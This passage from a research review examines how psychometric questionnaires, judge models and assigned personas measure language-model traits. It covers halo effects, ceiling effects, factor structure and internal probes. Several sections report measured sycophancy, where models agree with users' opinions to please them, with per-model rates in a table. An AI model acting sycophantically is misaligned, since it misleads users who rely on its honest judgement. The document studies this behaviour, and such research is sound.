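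Contreras's results also show how much an estimated relation can depend on scoring. The deference and guardedness factors correlated at 0.09, but when Contreras averaged each factor's items into a score for each model, the two scores correlated at −0.64. One possible reason is that an averaged score also picks up other traits its items measure. An earlier version of the analysis had also failed to reverse-score some items. Its guardedness score correlated at −0.42 with the correct one, and fixing the mistake removed a positive correlation between self-reported and rated guardedness. Testers should therefore publish the direction in which they score each item, compute each relation in more than one way, and check the scores against behaviour in every persona.

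Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, investigated when self-reports do predict behaviour. They gave 11 models a Big Five questionnaire and questionnaires about their attitudes and intentions towards specific tasks, such as how carefully they intended to turn over cards in a gambling game. The Big Five scores predicted almost none of the behaviour. The task-specific answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average across tests of risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation.

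Much of this agreement depended on the questionnaire and the task sharing a conversation. For sycophancy, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour fell from 0.47 to −0.07 when the two were in separate conversations. The self-reports stayed fairly similar across the two arrangements (*r* = 0.59), but the behaviour did not (*r* = −0.02), so filling in the questionnaire had evidently changed how the model behaved. For honesty, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.53. Persona prompts made the self-reports steadier but did not make the behaviour match them.

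The same effect could link two traits, more strongly in some personas than in others, so testers should measure each trait in a new conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues also repeated their analysis with difference scores, which subtract the answer under one policy from the answer under the opposite policy. Any response style that affects both answers equally cancels out.

### Judges that give one overall impression

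Replacing the questionnaire with a judge model introduces a different shared error, the halo effect, in which the judge's overall impression of a reply influences every rating. A well-written reply may get a higher rating for candour and a lower one for deference than it deserves. Reverse-keyed rating statements don't solve this, because the impression shifts ratings towards the desirable end of the scale, whichever end that is. Like a shared response bias, the halo effect can make unrelated traits appear correlated. The correlation is negative when a good impression raises one rating and lowers the other, and it will be stronger in a persona whose replies vary more in quality.

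*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured the halo effect in 12 judge models that scored 977 Portuguese essays on five writing skills. The raw correlations between the skills were between 0.48 and 0.79, but these don't demonstrate a halo effect, since people who are good at one writing skill tend to be good at others. After a statistical model accounted for essay quality and judge severity, correlations of 0.15 to 0.49 remained. When judges and people scored the same English essays on the same criteria, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more susceptible of the two human raters.

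Asking for each score in a separate request roughly halved the halo effect, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16 in six of the cheaper judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has judges assess one criterion at a time for this reason. Some halo will remain, because the same polished prose can influence a judge in both requests. Pairing the deference score from one run with the candour score from another removes the effect of chance features of a single reply, but not of features that impress the judge in every run.

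Halo also depends on which model is the judge. Sunkavalli's measure of it rose from 0.25 for Amazon's Nova Lite to 0.49 for its successor, Nova 2 Lite, but fell from 0.38 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick. If a tester scored one persona before a judge was updated and another afterwards, the update alone could change the correlations. Testers should score every persona with the same version of the judge, and if that version becomes unavailable, they should rescore all the replies with its replacement.

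Reply length can also create a correlation between ratings of two traits. In Contreras's study, the judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. The judges' ratings of responsiveness were barely related to length, so testers need to check each trait separately. If length affects the ratings of both traits, testers can compare replies of similar length or adjust for length statistically. But an honest criticism may need more words than a vague compliment, so the adjustment could also remove part of a real relation. Testers should report the correlation with and without the adjustment.

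### Scores at the ends of the scale

Scores that bunch at one end of the scale leave little variation to correlate. In Contreras's study, all 25 models rejected a deferential description of themselves, with average scores between 1.01 and 1.98 on a five-point scale. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that judges' scores were inflated and bunched near the top, with many ties.

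The measured correlation weakens as more scores reach the scale's maximum. Suppose deference and candour are normally distributed and correlate at −0.60. If a persona is so candid that half its replies would score at or above the maximum for candour, the measured correlation is −0.51. If 84% would, it is −0.36. The persona's average candour has risen, and the relation appears weaker only because the most candid replies all get the same score.

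Testers should report the share of each persona's scores that fall at the top and bottom of the scale. In a pilot study, they can look for situations in which every persona's scores vary, such as requests where even a blunt persona might soften its criticism. Statistical methods for censored data can also estimate what the correlation would have been if the scale had no limits, though they depend on assumptions about how scores beyond those limits would be distributed.

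Judges may also compress their scores towards the middle of the scale, as they did in several studies cited by *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026). If this shrinks every distance by the same proportion, correlations don't change. On a coarse scale, however, rounding then gives the same score to replies that differ. Sunkavalli found compression on two of four sets of English essays, none on the third, and the opposite on the fourth, so no standard correction will work. It is safer to ask the judge which of two replies is more candid, and to show each pair in both orders.

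### Items that count towards two traits

One of Contreras's items describes a tendency to express agreement with an opinion rather than object to it. The item could reasonably count towards deference and against candour. If a tester includes it in both scales, the shared item itself produces part of the negative correlation between them.

Suppose two scales have ten items each, and three of those items appear in both scales with opposite keying. If all items have equal variances and different items are uncorrelated, the scales correlate at −3/10 = −0.30. In a persona whose disagreement with the user varies much more from one situation to the next, the three shared items might have four times the variance of the others. The correlation then becomes −12/(12 + 7) ≈ −0.63, even though different items are still uncorrelated. Items that are only similar in wording produce a smaller error of the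 same kind.

Before collecting any data, Contreras revised items that seemed to belong to more than one trait, and merged sensitivity to criticism into another trait because both included giving way when a user objects. Testers can also ask people to sort the items without telling them which scale each came from, then drop any item assigned to more than one trait. Instructions for judges should be checked for overlap too. If the instructions define candour partly as willingness to disagree and deference partly as unwillingness to disagree, the two ratings will be correlated however carefully the judge applies the definitions.

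### Personas that differ too little or too much

Correlations also depend on how much the personas differ. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,144 personas, each specified by 26 attributes, and had eight models answer a Big Five questionnaire as each one. They call the loss of differences between personas "persona collapse." On average, 2,058 people used the equivalent of 3.69 of the five answer options on each item. Seven of the models used fewer, and one of those seven chose the midpoint for 84% of its answers. Adding more personas barely helped.

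More detailed descriptions may make different personas more alike. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) measured how far apart personas were in a model's internal activity. In one version of Qwen, the average distance fell from 14.38 when the descriptions gave only age and gender to 5.90 when they were most detailed. The simple personas also predicted marketing outcomes more accurately than detailed customer profiles did (62% compared with 53%). A detailed life story, which is recommended for making a model portray one specific person, may reduce the variation between runs of one persona, but it may also reduce the differences between personas.

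Models can also exaggerate differences. In Xiao and colleagues' study, the "high" and "low" personas differed by more than six standard deviations in the models that followed their assigned trait levels most closely. Psychologists already consider a difference of two standard deviations between groups of people to be huge.

Suppose that candour falls as deference rises across a varied set of personas, with a correlation of −0.50. If a model portrays the same personas with half the spread in deference, while the slope and the scatter around it stay the same, the correlation weakens to −0.28. With three times the original spread, it strengthens to −0.87. In all three cases, each extra point of deference goes with the same loss of candour. Testers should therefore report each trait's standard deviation and compare slopes as well as correlations. Noise in the deference scores flattens the slope,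 so testers should also check that the scores are equally reliable in each set of personas.

The calculation assumes that the scatter doesn't change, but it may shrink as well. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer workplace questionnaires using the profiles of real Lithuanian employees. The standard deviation of a simulated respondent's answers was 0.79, compared with 1.19 for a real one. They also tested seven indirect effects, in which one variable influences another through a third. None appeared in the employees' answers, but four were statistically significant in the models' answers. A model that fills in a persona from a stereotype could produce this result, because it omits the individual quirks that weaken relations among real people.

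This is clearly a measurement error when personas are used to learn how traits are related in people, but for someone studying the model itself, it may be a real feature of how the model portrays characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* found that variation across personas in one large Qwen model was concentrated in fewer dimensions after harmful fine-tuning. If behaviour narrowed in the same way, the correlations between traits across that model's personas would probably become stronger, and the change would be real. A tester would need to find the same narrowing in another format to distinguish it from an artefact of the questionnaire. Xiao and colleagues' results suggest that this check is hard to pass, since the model with the least varied personality answers gave some of the most varied answers to moral questions.

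## Questionnaires answered in many personas

Most researchers who give a model many personas want to know whether it can stand in for a population of people. They describe a character in the prompt, have the model fill in a questionnaire as that character, repeat this for dozens or thousands of characters, and correlate the scores across them. This measures between-persona structure, meaning which traits go together across the characters a model portrays. Each character usually contributes one set of answers, so the method can't show whether two traits, such as deference and candour, are related differently within one character than another.

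### Orderly scores without the human factors

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items. Each prompt included one of 50 short biographies, such as one of a person who works in an animal shelter and loves mushroom ravioli. The researchers combined the biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer options, which gave 1,250 sets of answers per model. Each model answered every item in a separate prompt, so earlier answers couldn't influence later ones.

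If the scores are orderly, extraversion on one questionnaire should correlate strongly with extraversion on the other, and much less with the other four traits. The larger instruction-tuned models mostly met this standard. In the six base models, the average correlation between the two questionnaires' scores for the same trait was between −0.01 and 0.05. The researchers also ran an exploratory factor analysis of the 300-item questionnaire and counted how many items loaded on the factor for their own trait. The table gives average correlations for four of the instruction-tuned models.

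| Model | Same trait, two questionnaires | Different traits | Items on the expected factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.39 | Over 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.42 | Over 72% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 | Under 45% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.44 | Under 45% |

Sühr and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion later that year. Their experiment with 100 personas used short biographies of the same kind and a 60-item questionnaire. When people answer this questionnaire, a principal component analysis finds five clean blocks of items, one for each trait. None of the three models tested produced these blocks. GPT-4 came closest, partly separating statements such as "I am extraverted" from their opposites.

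The two results are compatible because one is about total scores and the other is about single items. In Mixtral's data, totals for the same trait agreed at 0.80 across the two questionnaires, yet fewer than half of the items loaded on their intended factors. A total averages 60 items in the longer questionnaire, so it can track its trait fairly well even if many of those items are also affected by something else, which a factor analysis reveals.

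Cronbach's α, a common check on questionnaires, doesn't reveal them either. For *k* standardised items with an average correlation of *ρ*, α equals *kρ*/[1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]. GPT-4's α was about 0.90 with 12 items per trait, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.43 between items for the same trait. But α would still be 0.90 if those items correlated just as strongly with every other trait's items, and there would then be one factor instead of five. Sühr and colleagues therefore warn against treating a high α as evidence of a trait when the factor model fits badly.

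They suggest two other reasons for the disagreement. The 300-item questionnaire may suit language models better, partly because longer tests are more reliable, or Google's PaLM models may have been better at simulating people. They also report that the strict five-factor model fits people imperfectly. Its comparative fit index was 0.71 for human answers to a similar questionnaire and 0.58 at best for the language models' answers, so by this index it fits both imperfectly, but the language models' answers worse.

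The 1,250 answer sets are also hard to treat as a population because they come from only 50 characters, each in 25 wordings. Serapio-García and colleagues give this duplication as one reason for not relying on their factor analysis. If one way of presenting the options raises all ratings, the correlations among the five traits across the 1,250 sets will partly reflect wording. Reporting the wordings and the characters separately, as in the crossed design, would show how much of the average correlation of about 0.4 between different traits comes from each.

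What made the answers vary also affected the results in Sühr and colleagues' experiments. In one condition, they gave the model no persona, set its first answer to one of the five options, and let it answer the other 59 questions in the same conversation. Llama 2's answers then formed two components, a different pattern from the one it produced with personas.

### Newer models and familiar questionnaires

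Later results are mixed. Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours*, ran confirmatory factor analyses on models' answers under several styles of persona prompt and could not recover the Big Five, most likely because the supposed factors were too highly correlated. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) used four more recent models, including Qwen 3.5 Plus, and a method that groups items by their correlations. "Is talkative" and "is reserved" (reverse-scored) fell into one group, "does a thorough job" and "can be somewhat careless" into another, and so on for each trait. These assignments held in at least 99% of resampled data sets.

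So the absence of five factors in 2023 was not a permanent limit of language models. However, these items come from the 44-item Big Five Inventory, a widely used questionnaire that models may have memorised. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested whether 21 models had memorised items and scoring rules and could choose answers to reach a target score, and found strong contamination by this questionnaire. A model that has memorised which items belong to each trait can answer them consistently within each persona, and its answers will then form five clear groups. New items that measure the same traits in unfamiliar words would be a better test.

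### Predicting one questionnaire from another

Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, based each persona on a real person, one of 272 Taiwanese university students who had answered seven questionnaires. These covered empathy, mood, peace of mind, the Big Five, independence and interdependence, life satisfaction and loneliness. For each student, they put the answers to one questionnaire in the prompt as the persona and had the model predict the answers to the other six, one item at a time. They repeated this with each of the seven questionnaires as the persona.

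The researchers tested 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, half of them base models and half instruction-tuned, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The seven questionnaires contain 16 subscales. For each model, the researchers correlated students' real scores on one subscale with the model's predicted scores on another, and compared these correlations with the ones among the students' real scores. The alignment is the correlation between the two sets of correlations, so it measures how closely the model's pattern matches the students'. The slope is above 1 if the model exaggerates the strength of the correlations.

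The slope and the alignment both rose with model size. In the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen, the slope was 0.52, so relations between subscales were about half as strong as in the students. In the largest, the slope was 1.53 and the alignment was 0.81. That alignment is high, but two random halves of the student sample generally agreed with each other more closely than the models agreed with the students.

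Some exaggeration is expected, because noise in short questionnaires weakens the correlations among real people. Hsu and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each human correlation by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. With one score per questionnaire, the slopes for models of at least 7 billion parameters were still 1.19 to 1.39. With all 16 subscales, they fell to between 0.62 and 0.92, which would mean that the models understated the relations. The researchers trust the first result more, because the Big Five subscales have only two items each and reliability estimates as low as 0.30, so the correction inflates the human correlations too much. Using only the five most reliable subscales gave slopes of 1.22 to 1.36, which supports their interpretation, although this analysis included only 10 pairs of subscales.

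Even if the exaggeration is real, it needn't be a distortion. What follows is a derivation that Hsu and colleagues don't give. Suppose a statistician forecasts each student's loneliness from their Big Five answers with the best linear formula. The correlation between extraversion and the forecast is

*r*/*R*

where *r* is the correlation between extraversion and real loneliness, and *R* is the correlation between the forecast and real loneliness. If *r* is −0.30 and *R* is 0.60, the result is −0.50. Students with identical Big Five answers differ in loneliness for reasons those answers don't reveal. The forecast leaves these differences out, so it is more closely tied to extraversion than loneliness itself is. The slope here would be 1/0.60 ≈ 1.67. If both scores had a reliability of 0.80, correcting for it would bring the slope down only to 0.80/0.60 ≈ 1.33, in the middle of the range that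 Hsu and colleagues found.

The models' predictions are forecasts of this kind, since the researchers took the most probable answer to each item. A model that portrayed 272 individuals, each with their own quirks, would have a slope closer to 1. An earlier study by Liu and colleagues, which used only Big Five answers as personas, found corrected slopes near 1 and attributed the exaggeration to noise being filtered out. The two studies differ in design and in how they handled reliability, so it remains unclear whether the exaggeration needs any further explanation.

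This experiment measures how traits relate across personas by pairing real scores with predicted ones. It does not include the model's default persona or measure variation within a persona.

### Internal measurements

Hsu and colleagues also looked for the human pattern inside the models. For each of the 16 subscales, they wrote prompts describing a respondent who gave the highest possible answers on that subscale and random answers on everything else, and matching prompts with the lowest possible answers. They had the model process open-ended questions under both sets of prompts, then subtracted its average internal activity under the low prompts from its average under the high prompts to get one direction per subscale. If the model represents loneliness and low life satisfaction as similar, for example, raising loneliness should shift the activity in much the same way as lowering life satisfaction.

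The similarities among the 16 directions matched the students' correlations best in Qwen 14B Instruct, with a Mantel correlation of 0.66. The correlation was 0.42 in Qwen 7B Instruct and 0.37 in Llama 8B Instruct. No base model exceeded 0.14. The small instruction-tuned models were also near zero, but their directions were so unreliable that these results are weak evidence. Adjusting for similar wording among the items barely changed the results, so wording doesn't explain the match. The choice of layer had a larger effect, and the correlation for Qwen 14B Instruct fell to 0.51 when the researchers used a layer at a fixed depth in every model.

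Models with a closer internal match also tended to exaggerate more in their answers (*r* = 0.68 across the 14 versions, interval 0.19 to 0.87). But the match isn't necessary for exaggeration, since Qwen 14B's base version had a slope of 1.28 with an internal match of only 0.13. Hsu and colleagues also tried adding directions to the model's activity while it answered. In one run, the resulting changes across subscales weakly resembled the human pattern (*r* = 0.28), and in another the resemblance was not significant. They don't claim that the models use these directions when predicting students' answers.

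Base models gave different results on their second internal measure. They trained a linear formula, called a probe, to predict a student's real answer from the network's activity just before the model answered. The correlations computed from these predictions had slopes of 1.38 to 1.77 in all nine models tested, and the slopes for base models were close to those for their instruction-tuned versions (1.63 and 1.70 for Llama 8B). One possible explanation is that base models contain the human pattern and instruction tuning brings it out.

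The probe is weak evidence for that. The prompt contains the student's answers to one questionnaire, and the network's activity presumably carries them forward. The probe learns from other students' real answers how that questionnaire relates to the one it predicts. It could therefore recover human correlations even if the network had only stored the prompt and had no information about how loneliness relates to extraversion. This may be why the probe slopes differ so little between a model with half a billion parameters and one with 14 billion. The procedure also inflates slopes, returning values between about 1.03 and 1.56 on artificial data with a true slope of 1.

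The first measure doesn't have this weakness, because the researchers built the directions without using any student's answers. Its results suggest that larger instruction-tuned models represent characters in a way that partly follows the relations among human traits. It is still unclear whether instruction tuning creates this arrangement or only makes it detectable.

### Question order

For some models, the order of a questionnaire's items changes the answers. *CAPE* (2025) compared items in random order, items grouped by trait, and items that rotated through the Big Five traits. The average trait profiles of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo stayed stable, but those of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B shifted considerably, especially when the items were grouped by trait.

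In *The Dual Nature of LLM Persona*, Yuan (2026) examined whether question order affects correlations as well as averages. GPT-4o answered a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as an American and as a Chinese-American persona, and Yuan built a correlation matrix from each run. The abstract reports results as percentages without naming the measure, which is most likely success at telling the two personas apart. Randomising the order lowered this measure by 21% for ordinary trait scores. For the matrices, it fell by 42% when the runs had different orders but recovered to 84% when they shared one, compared with 76% for trait scores.

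Yuan concludes that a persona's correlation structure is not intrinsic but depends on the order of the questions. Part of this result may simply come from how the matrices pair the answers. One run contains a single answer to each item, so correlating extraversion with agreeableness requires pairing each extraversion item with an agreeableness item. Suppose the answers to three extraversion items are 1, 3 and 5, and the answers to three agreeableness items are 2, 3 and 4. Paired in that order, they correlate at +1. If a shuffle reverses the agreeableness items, the pairs become 1 and 4, 3 and 3, and 5 and 2, and the correlation is −1, although the model has given the same answers. If Yuan paired items by their position in the questionnaire, the changed pairing would cause part of the collapse. Restoring each item to a fixed position before computing the matrix would remove that part and leave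 any real effect of order.

Of the studies that use personas, Yuan's comes closest to measuring how traits relate within one persona, because its matrix describes variation across questions while the persona stays the same. If the percentages are success rates, the two personas' matrices differ when both use the same order. But each trait has only ten items, so a few different answers could change the matrix noticeably. One model and two similar personas are also too few to show how much trait relations usually change.

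Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, tested the effect of question order on a much larger scale. Their framework, PERSIST, covers 25 open models and 250 random orders. Larger models answered more consistently, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. Asking models to reason before answering generally increased the variation, as did a persona based on the diagnostic criteria for schizophrenia. A Buddhist monk persona reduced it.

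PERSIST measures the levels and variability of traits, not the correlations between them. But differences in variability between personas can distort comparisons of correlations, because noise weakens correlations. Suppose the true correlation between two traits is −0.60 in both the monk and the schizophrenia persona. If the scores on both traits have a reliability of 0.90 in the monk persona and 0.60 in the schizophrenia persona, the measured correlations will be −0.54 and −0.36. A tester could easily mistake this for a change in how the traits are related. Testers can avoid this error by estimating reliability separately in each persona, and PERSIST's repeated question orders are well suited to that.

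### Repeated runs and different models

Some studies that seem to contradict the persona results measured a different kind of variation. In *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation*, Münker (2025) had six models each complete a 32-item questionnaire about four styles of humour 1,000 times, without personas. He correlated the items across each model's 1,000 runs and compared the resulting 496 correlations with those from 1,071 people. The average cosine similarity was about 0.05 between models and people, compared with 0.82 between random groups of 100 people.

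Münker's experiment can't support the strong conclusion that models represent psychological constructs in a fundamentally different way from people. Every run had the same instructions, so the answers varied mainly because the model chose each one partly at random. These choices may be unrelated across items. If they are, the true correlations are close to zero and the measured ones are mostly noise. By chance alone, a cosine over 496 entries would typically be about 0.045 from zero.

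The highest similarity, 0.164 for Qwen 2.5 7B, is too large for this explanation. It occurred when the model could see its five previous answers, and it dropped to 0.004 when the model couldn't. Seeing earlier answers lets each choice influence the next, so a run that starts out joking may continue that way. In the terms of the crossed design, Münker measured covariance between runs, which isn't one of the four kinds of trait relation. But his results show that a tester can't obtain a population by running the default persona many times.

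In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) measured how traits correlate across models. They chose the best of five Big Five questionnaires, adapted its items to language models, and gave it to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Four of the five dimensions merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92, so the models evidently differed in one broad respect. This could be how favourably they describe themselves or a shared response bias. Instruction tuning shifted scores towards socially desirable traits relative to the base versions, which supports the first explanation.

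This is compatible with the five clean groups found in digital twins, because one model can portray many different characters and keep their traits distinct even when 244 models describe themselves in nearly the same terms. Models can also differ on more than one dimension, since Contreras found five factors, none of them reliably correlated with a Big Five trait. But when Contreras measured the same dimensions with scenarios instead of direct self-descriptions, the model rankings from the two methods were unrelated (average *r* = −0.07). The structure found across models therefore depends heavily on the questionnaire's content and format.

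### Changing the whole set of personas

A few studies changed the personas and compared the resulting correlations, which comes closer to testing stability. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) simulated groups of characters and tracked psychological states such as creativity and sense of safety in the group. It then recreated the characters for six nations by shifting their traits according to published cultural differences. The correlations among states differed from the original ones by an average of only 0.014 to 0.038, depending on the nation.

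The researchers describe this as exceptionally strong measurement invariance, although similar correlations don't establish invariance. More importantly, the test may not have been able to change the correlations. If every character's traits shift by the same amount, a model that responds in proportion will reproduce the old correlations almost automatically. The larger of two Gemma models also barely distinguished the six nations, and stable correlations would be expected if the personas hardly changed. The smaller model distinguished the nations strongly, so reporting its correlations separately would be more informative.

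The method used to set a persona may matter more than the persona's nationality. *BIG5-CHAT* (2024) produced personalities in three ways: by prompting, by fine-tuning on examples of text, and by training on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The researchers compared the correlations among the Big Five traits with those from 619,000 people, measuring distance as the square root of the sum of squared differences. The distance was 2.10 for prompting, 1.55 for fine-tuning and 2.06 for preference training. With five traits, this means that a typical correlation was off by about 0.47 for prompting and about 0.35 for fine-tuning.

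These distances also limit how similar the prompted and fine-tuned personalities can be to each other. Two matrices that lie 2.10 and 1.55 from the same third matrix must be at least 0.55 apart, or about 0.12 per correlation. Some of that difference may be noise, but it suggests that a relation measured under system prompts may not hold after training towards the same traits.

Prompts that name the traits can also strengthen their correlations. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024), models prompted to show particular traits followed the human pattern, in which agreeableness is low when Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy are high. The correlations were stronger than in people, and the researchers suspect that the explicit prompts are the reason. Such prompts ask for extreme characters, whose scores are more widely spread, and this wider spread is enough to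 strengthen the correlations.

### Knowledge of traits and dispositions to act

A model can reproduce human correlations without having any of the traits, according to the shared-data argument. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026) compared how people and models represent the similarity between traits. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.71 after the researchers removed pairs that could have inflated the result. A model with this information could fill in a missing questionnaire much as Hsu and colleagues' models did. A regression formula fitted to student data could do the same without having traits such as loneliness or agreeableness.

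Human-like correlations across personas are therefore poor evidence about the model's own dispositions. They show that it can portray characters whose traits correlate as people's do, which is useful for simulating surveys and fits the simulator view. But a model whose default persona had quite different trait relations could portray the same characters. Inferring dispositions from questionnaires is risky even without personas. Jung et al. (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, found that models' scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality didn't match their behaviour in practical tasks, and in some cases correlated negatively with it.

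Departures from the human pattern are more promising, because the human data can't explain them so easily. In all 14 versions of their models, Hsu and colleagues found that pairs of subscales that were unrelated among the students still tended to be positively correlated in the models' predictions. Something in the models or in the procedure adds this offset, which didn't clearly shrink as models got larger.

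The cause may simply be that a model shown many high numbers in a student's answers gives more high numbers itself. This would link almost any two subscales scored in the same direction. A tester could check this by reversing the numbering of the options in the persona's answers but not in the items to be predicted. If the offset disappeared or changed sign, the model would be copying numbers. If it stayed, it would be a better candidate for a tendency the model has in every persona, and the next step would be to look for it in behaviour.

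## Behaviour under assigned roles and reworded prompts

A model may rate a character as agreeable on a questionnaire but still contradict users when it plays that character. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, measured both the ratings and the behaviour in 13 open models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. They described 275 characters, including a private equity partner who strips the assets of struggling manufacturers and a therapist who helps victims of domestic abuse. Each model rated how well 40 statements about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy fitted each character, and these ratings gave the character an agreeableness score from 0 to 1.

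The model then played each character and replied to 4,950 messages in which a user stated an opinion and asked for agreement, for example that schools should abolish grades. Full agreement scored 1, partial agreement or partial disagreement 0.5, and disagreement 0. The researchers treated the average score as the character's sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The correlation between sycophancy and agreeableness across the 275 characters shows how these two traits vary together from persona to persona. Comparing the 13 models shows how much that correlation differs between models.

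The correlation between characters' agreeableness and sycophancy ranged from +0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B to −0.48 in OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. It was positive and statistically significant in nine models. The table gives results for nine of the 13 models. The slope is the expected difference in sycophancy between characters with agreeableness scores of 0 and 1.

| Model | *r* | Slope | Standard deviation of agreeableness | Sycophancy, default persona | Sycophancy, average over characters |
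|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.87 | +0.35 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| OLMo 3 7B | +0.85 | +0.23 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Granite 3.3 2B | +0.80 | +0.16 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| SmolLM3 3B | +0.42 | +0.86 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| MiniCPM4 8B | +0.22 | +0.07 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | +0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | −0.38 | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Yi 6B | −0.29 | −0.08 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
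| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | −0.06 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

SmolLM3's correlation is about half of Llama's, but its slope is more than twice as large, because SmolLM3 gave all the characters similar agreeableness scores.

The largest effect size given in the paper's abstract, 2.33, is probably a mistake. It would mean that the more agreeable half of the characters scored 2.33 standard deviations higher on sycophancy than the less agreeable half. The introduction attributes this figure to SmolLM3, but the results table gives 0.46 for SmolLM3 and a maximum of 1.28, for OLMo 3. The table is more likely to be right because its figures fit the reported group averages.

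### Different networks or poor portrayals

The simplest interpretation is that the relation depends on the network, since all the models played the same characters and answered the same messages. Chance can't explain the differences between models, because with 275 characters the 95% confidence interval for GPT-OSS runs from about −0.56 to −0.38. Random noise in the scores can't explain the negative correlations either, because it pulls correlations towards zero without reversing them. If the relation does depend on the network, that would count against the simulator view, which predicts similar between-persona structure in all well-trained models.

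But some of these models may not be trained well enough for that prediction to apply. Qwen 3 0.6B agreed with every message, whichever character it played. Yi barely distinguished the characters in its ratings. Splitting its 275 characters at the median agreeableness score put 258 in the upper group, which can happen only if many of them had exactly the median score.

GPT-OSS gave the characters different ratings, but its replies hardly differed between them. The more agreeable half of the characters averaged 0.395 for sycophancy and the less agreeable half averaged 0.410, so the most negative correlation in the study reflects a difference of 0.015 on a 0-to-1 scale.

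*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that models of this size portray people poorly. The researchers gave models with 7 to 9 billion parameters survey questions along with a demographic detail. The models got the direction of differences between human groups right only 57% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two random halves of the human respondents agreed on the direction 95% of the time.

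The scores at the positive end have problems too. Llama's characters agreed so rarely that the less agreeable half averaged 0.01 and the more agreeable half 0.09. The rank correlation, which ignores the size of differences, was only 0.58, so a few very agreeable characters probably account for much of the 0.87 correlation.

The scoring program may also have misread some replies. By default, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS write out their reasoning before they answer, and the researchers stopped every reply after 150 tokens (word fragments). If a reply didn't start with one of the permitted answers, the program searched the whole text for keywords such as "agree". A reply cut off mid-reasoning could therefore receive a score without containing an answer. This could explain Qwen 3's perfect 1.00, though only inspecting the replies would show whether it happened.

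A more basic problem is that agreement isn't always sycophantic. One message suggests that people who talk about their mental health at work just want attention. A compassionate therapist ought to disagree, while a ruthless investor might sincerely agree. If enough of the opinions are harsh, a model that portrays its characters' views accurately will show a negative correlation between agreeableness and agreement. GPT-OSS's correlation of −0.48 could then reflect more accurate portrayal than Llama's +0.87. The researchers could test this by pairing each opinion with its opposite and counting a character as sycophantic only if it agrees with both.

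Each model rated the characters itself, so the agreeableness scores differ between models. A weak correlation could mean that a model played the therapist as blunt or that it rated her as disagreeable. Using one set of ratings for all 13 models, preferably from people, would separate these possibilities.

Poor portrayal and scoring problems could explain why four of the models show no positive correlation, but they are a less convincing explanation for the difference between Llama and MiniCPM4. Both have 8 billion parameters and spread the characters over a similar range of agreeableness, yet the correlation is 0.87 for Llama and 0.22 for MiniCPM4. So the strength of the relation probably depends on the network or its training, but there is only weak evidence that its sign also depends on them.

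### The default persona doesn't fit the pattern

All nine models with a positive correlation were less sycophantic on average when playing a character than in their default persona. Llama's sycophancy fell from 0.36 to 0.05. Shah and colleagues suggest that an explicit description gives the model a definite character to stick to. Another possible reason is that many of the characters are professionals with firm opinions.

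Whatever the reason, the default persona is not just another agreeable character. The line fitted to Llama's characters is

sycophancy = −0.11 + 0.35 × agreeableness

so a character with the highest possible agreeableness would be expected to score 0.24, well short of the default persona's 0.36. The default persona also lies above the end of the line in Granite, MiniCPM4 and Phi-4 Mini. A developer who estimated the relation from assigned characters and applied it to the default persona would underestimate sycophancy in these four models, however agreeable the default persona is. The mistake could equally happen in reverse, since a developer who has tested only the default persona knows very little about where the characters lie.

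### Personas that change self-descriptions more than actions

Han and colleagues found a much weaker effect on behaviour. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models a persona described with words for agreeableness and, in a separate experiment, one described with words for self-regulation. Each persona was written in three styles. They then used logistic regressions to test how well a model's scores predicted whether the persona was in use, where a coefficient of zero means that a score has no predictive value.

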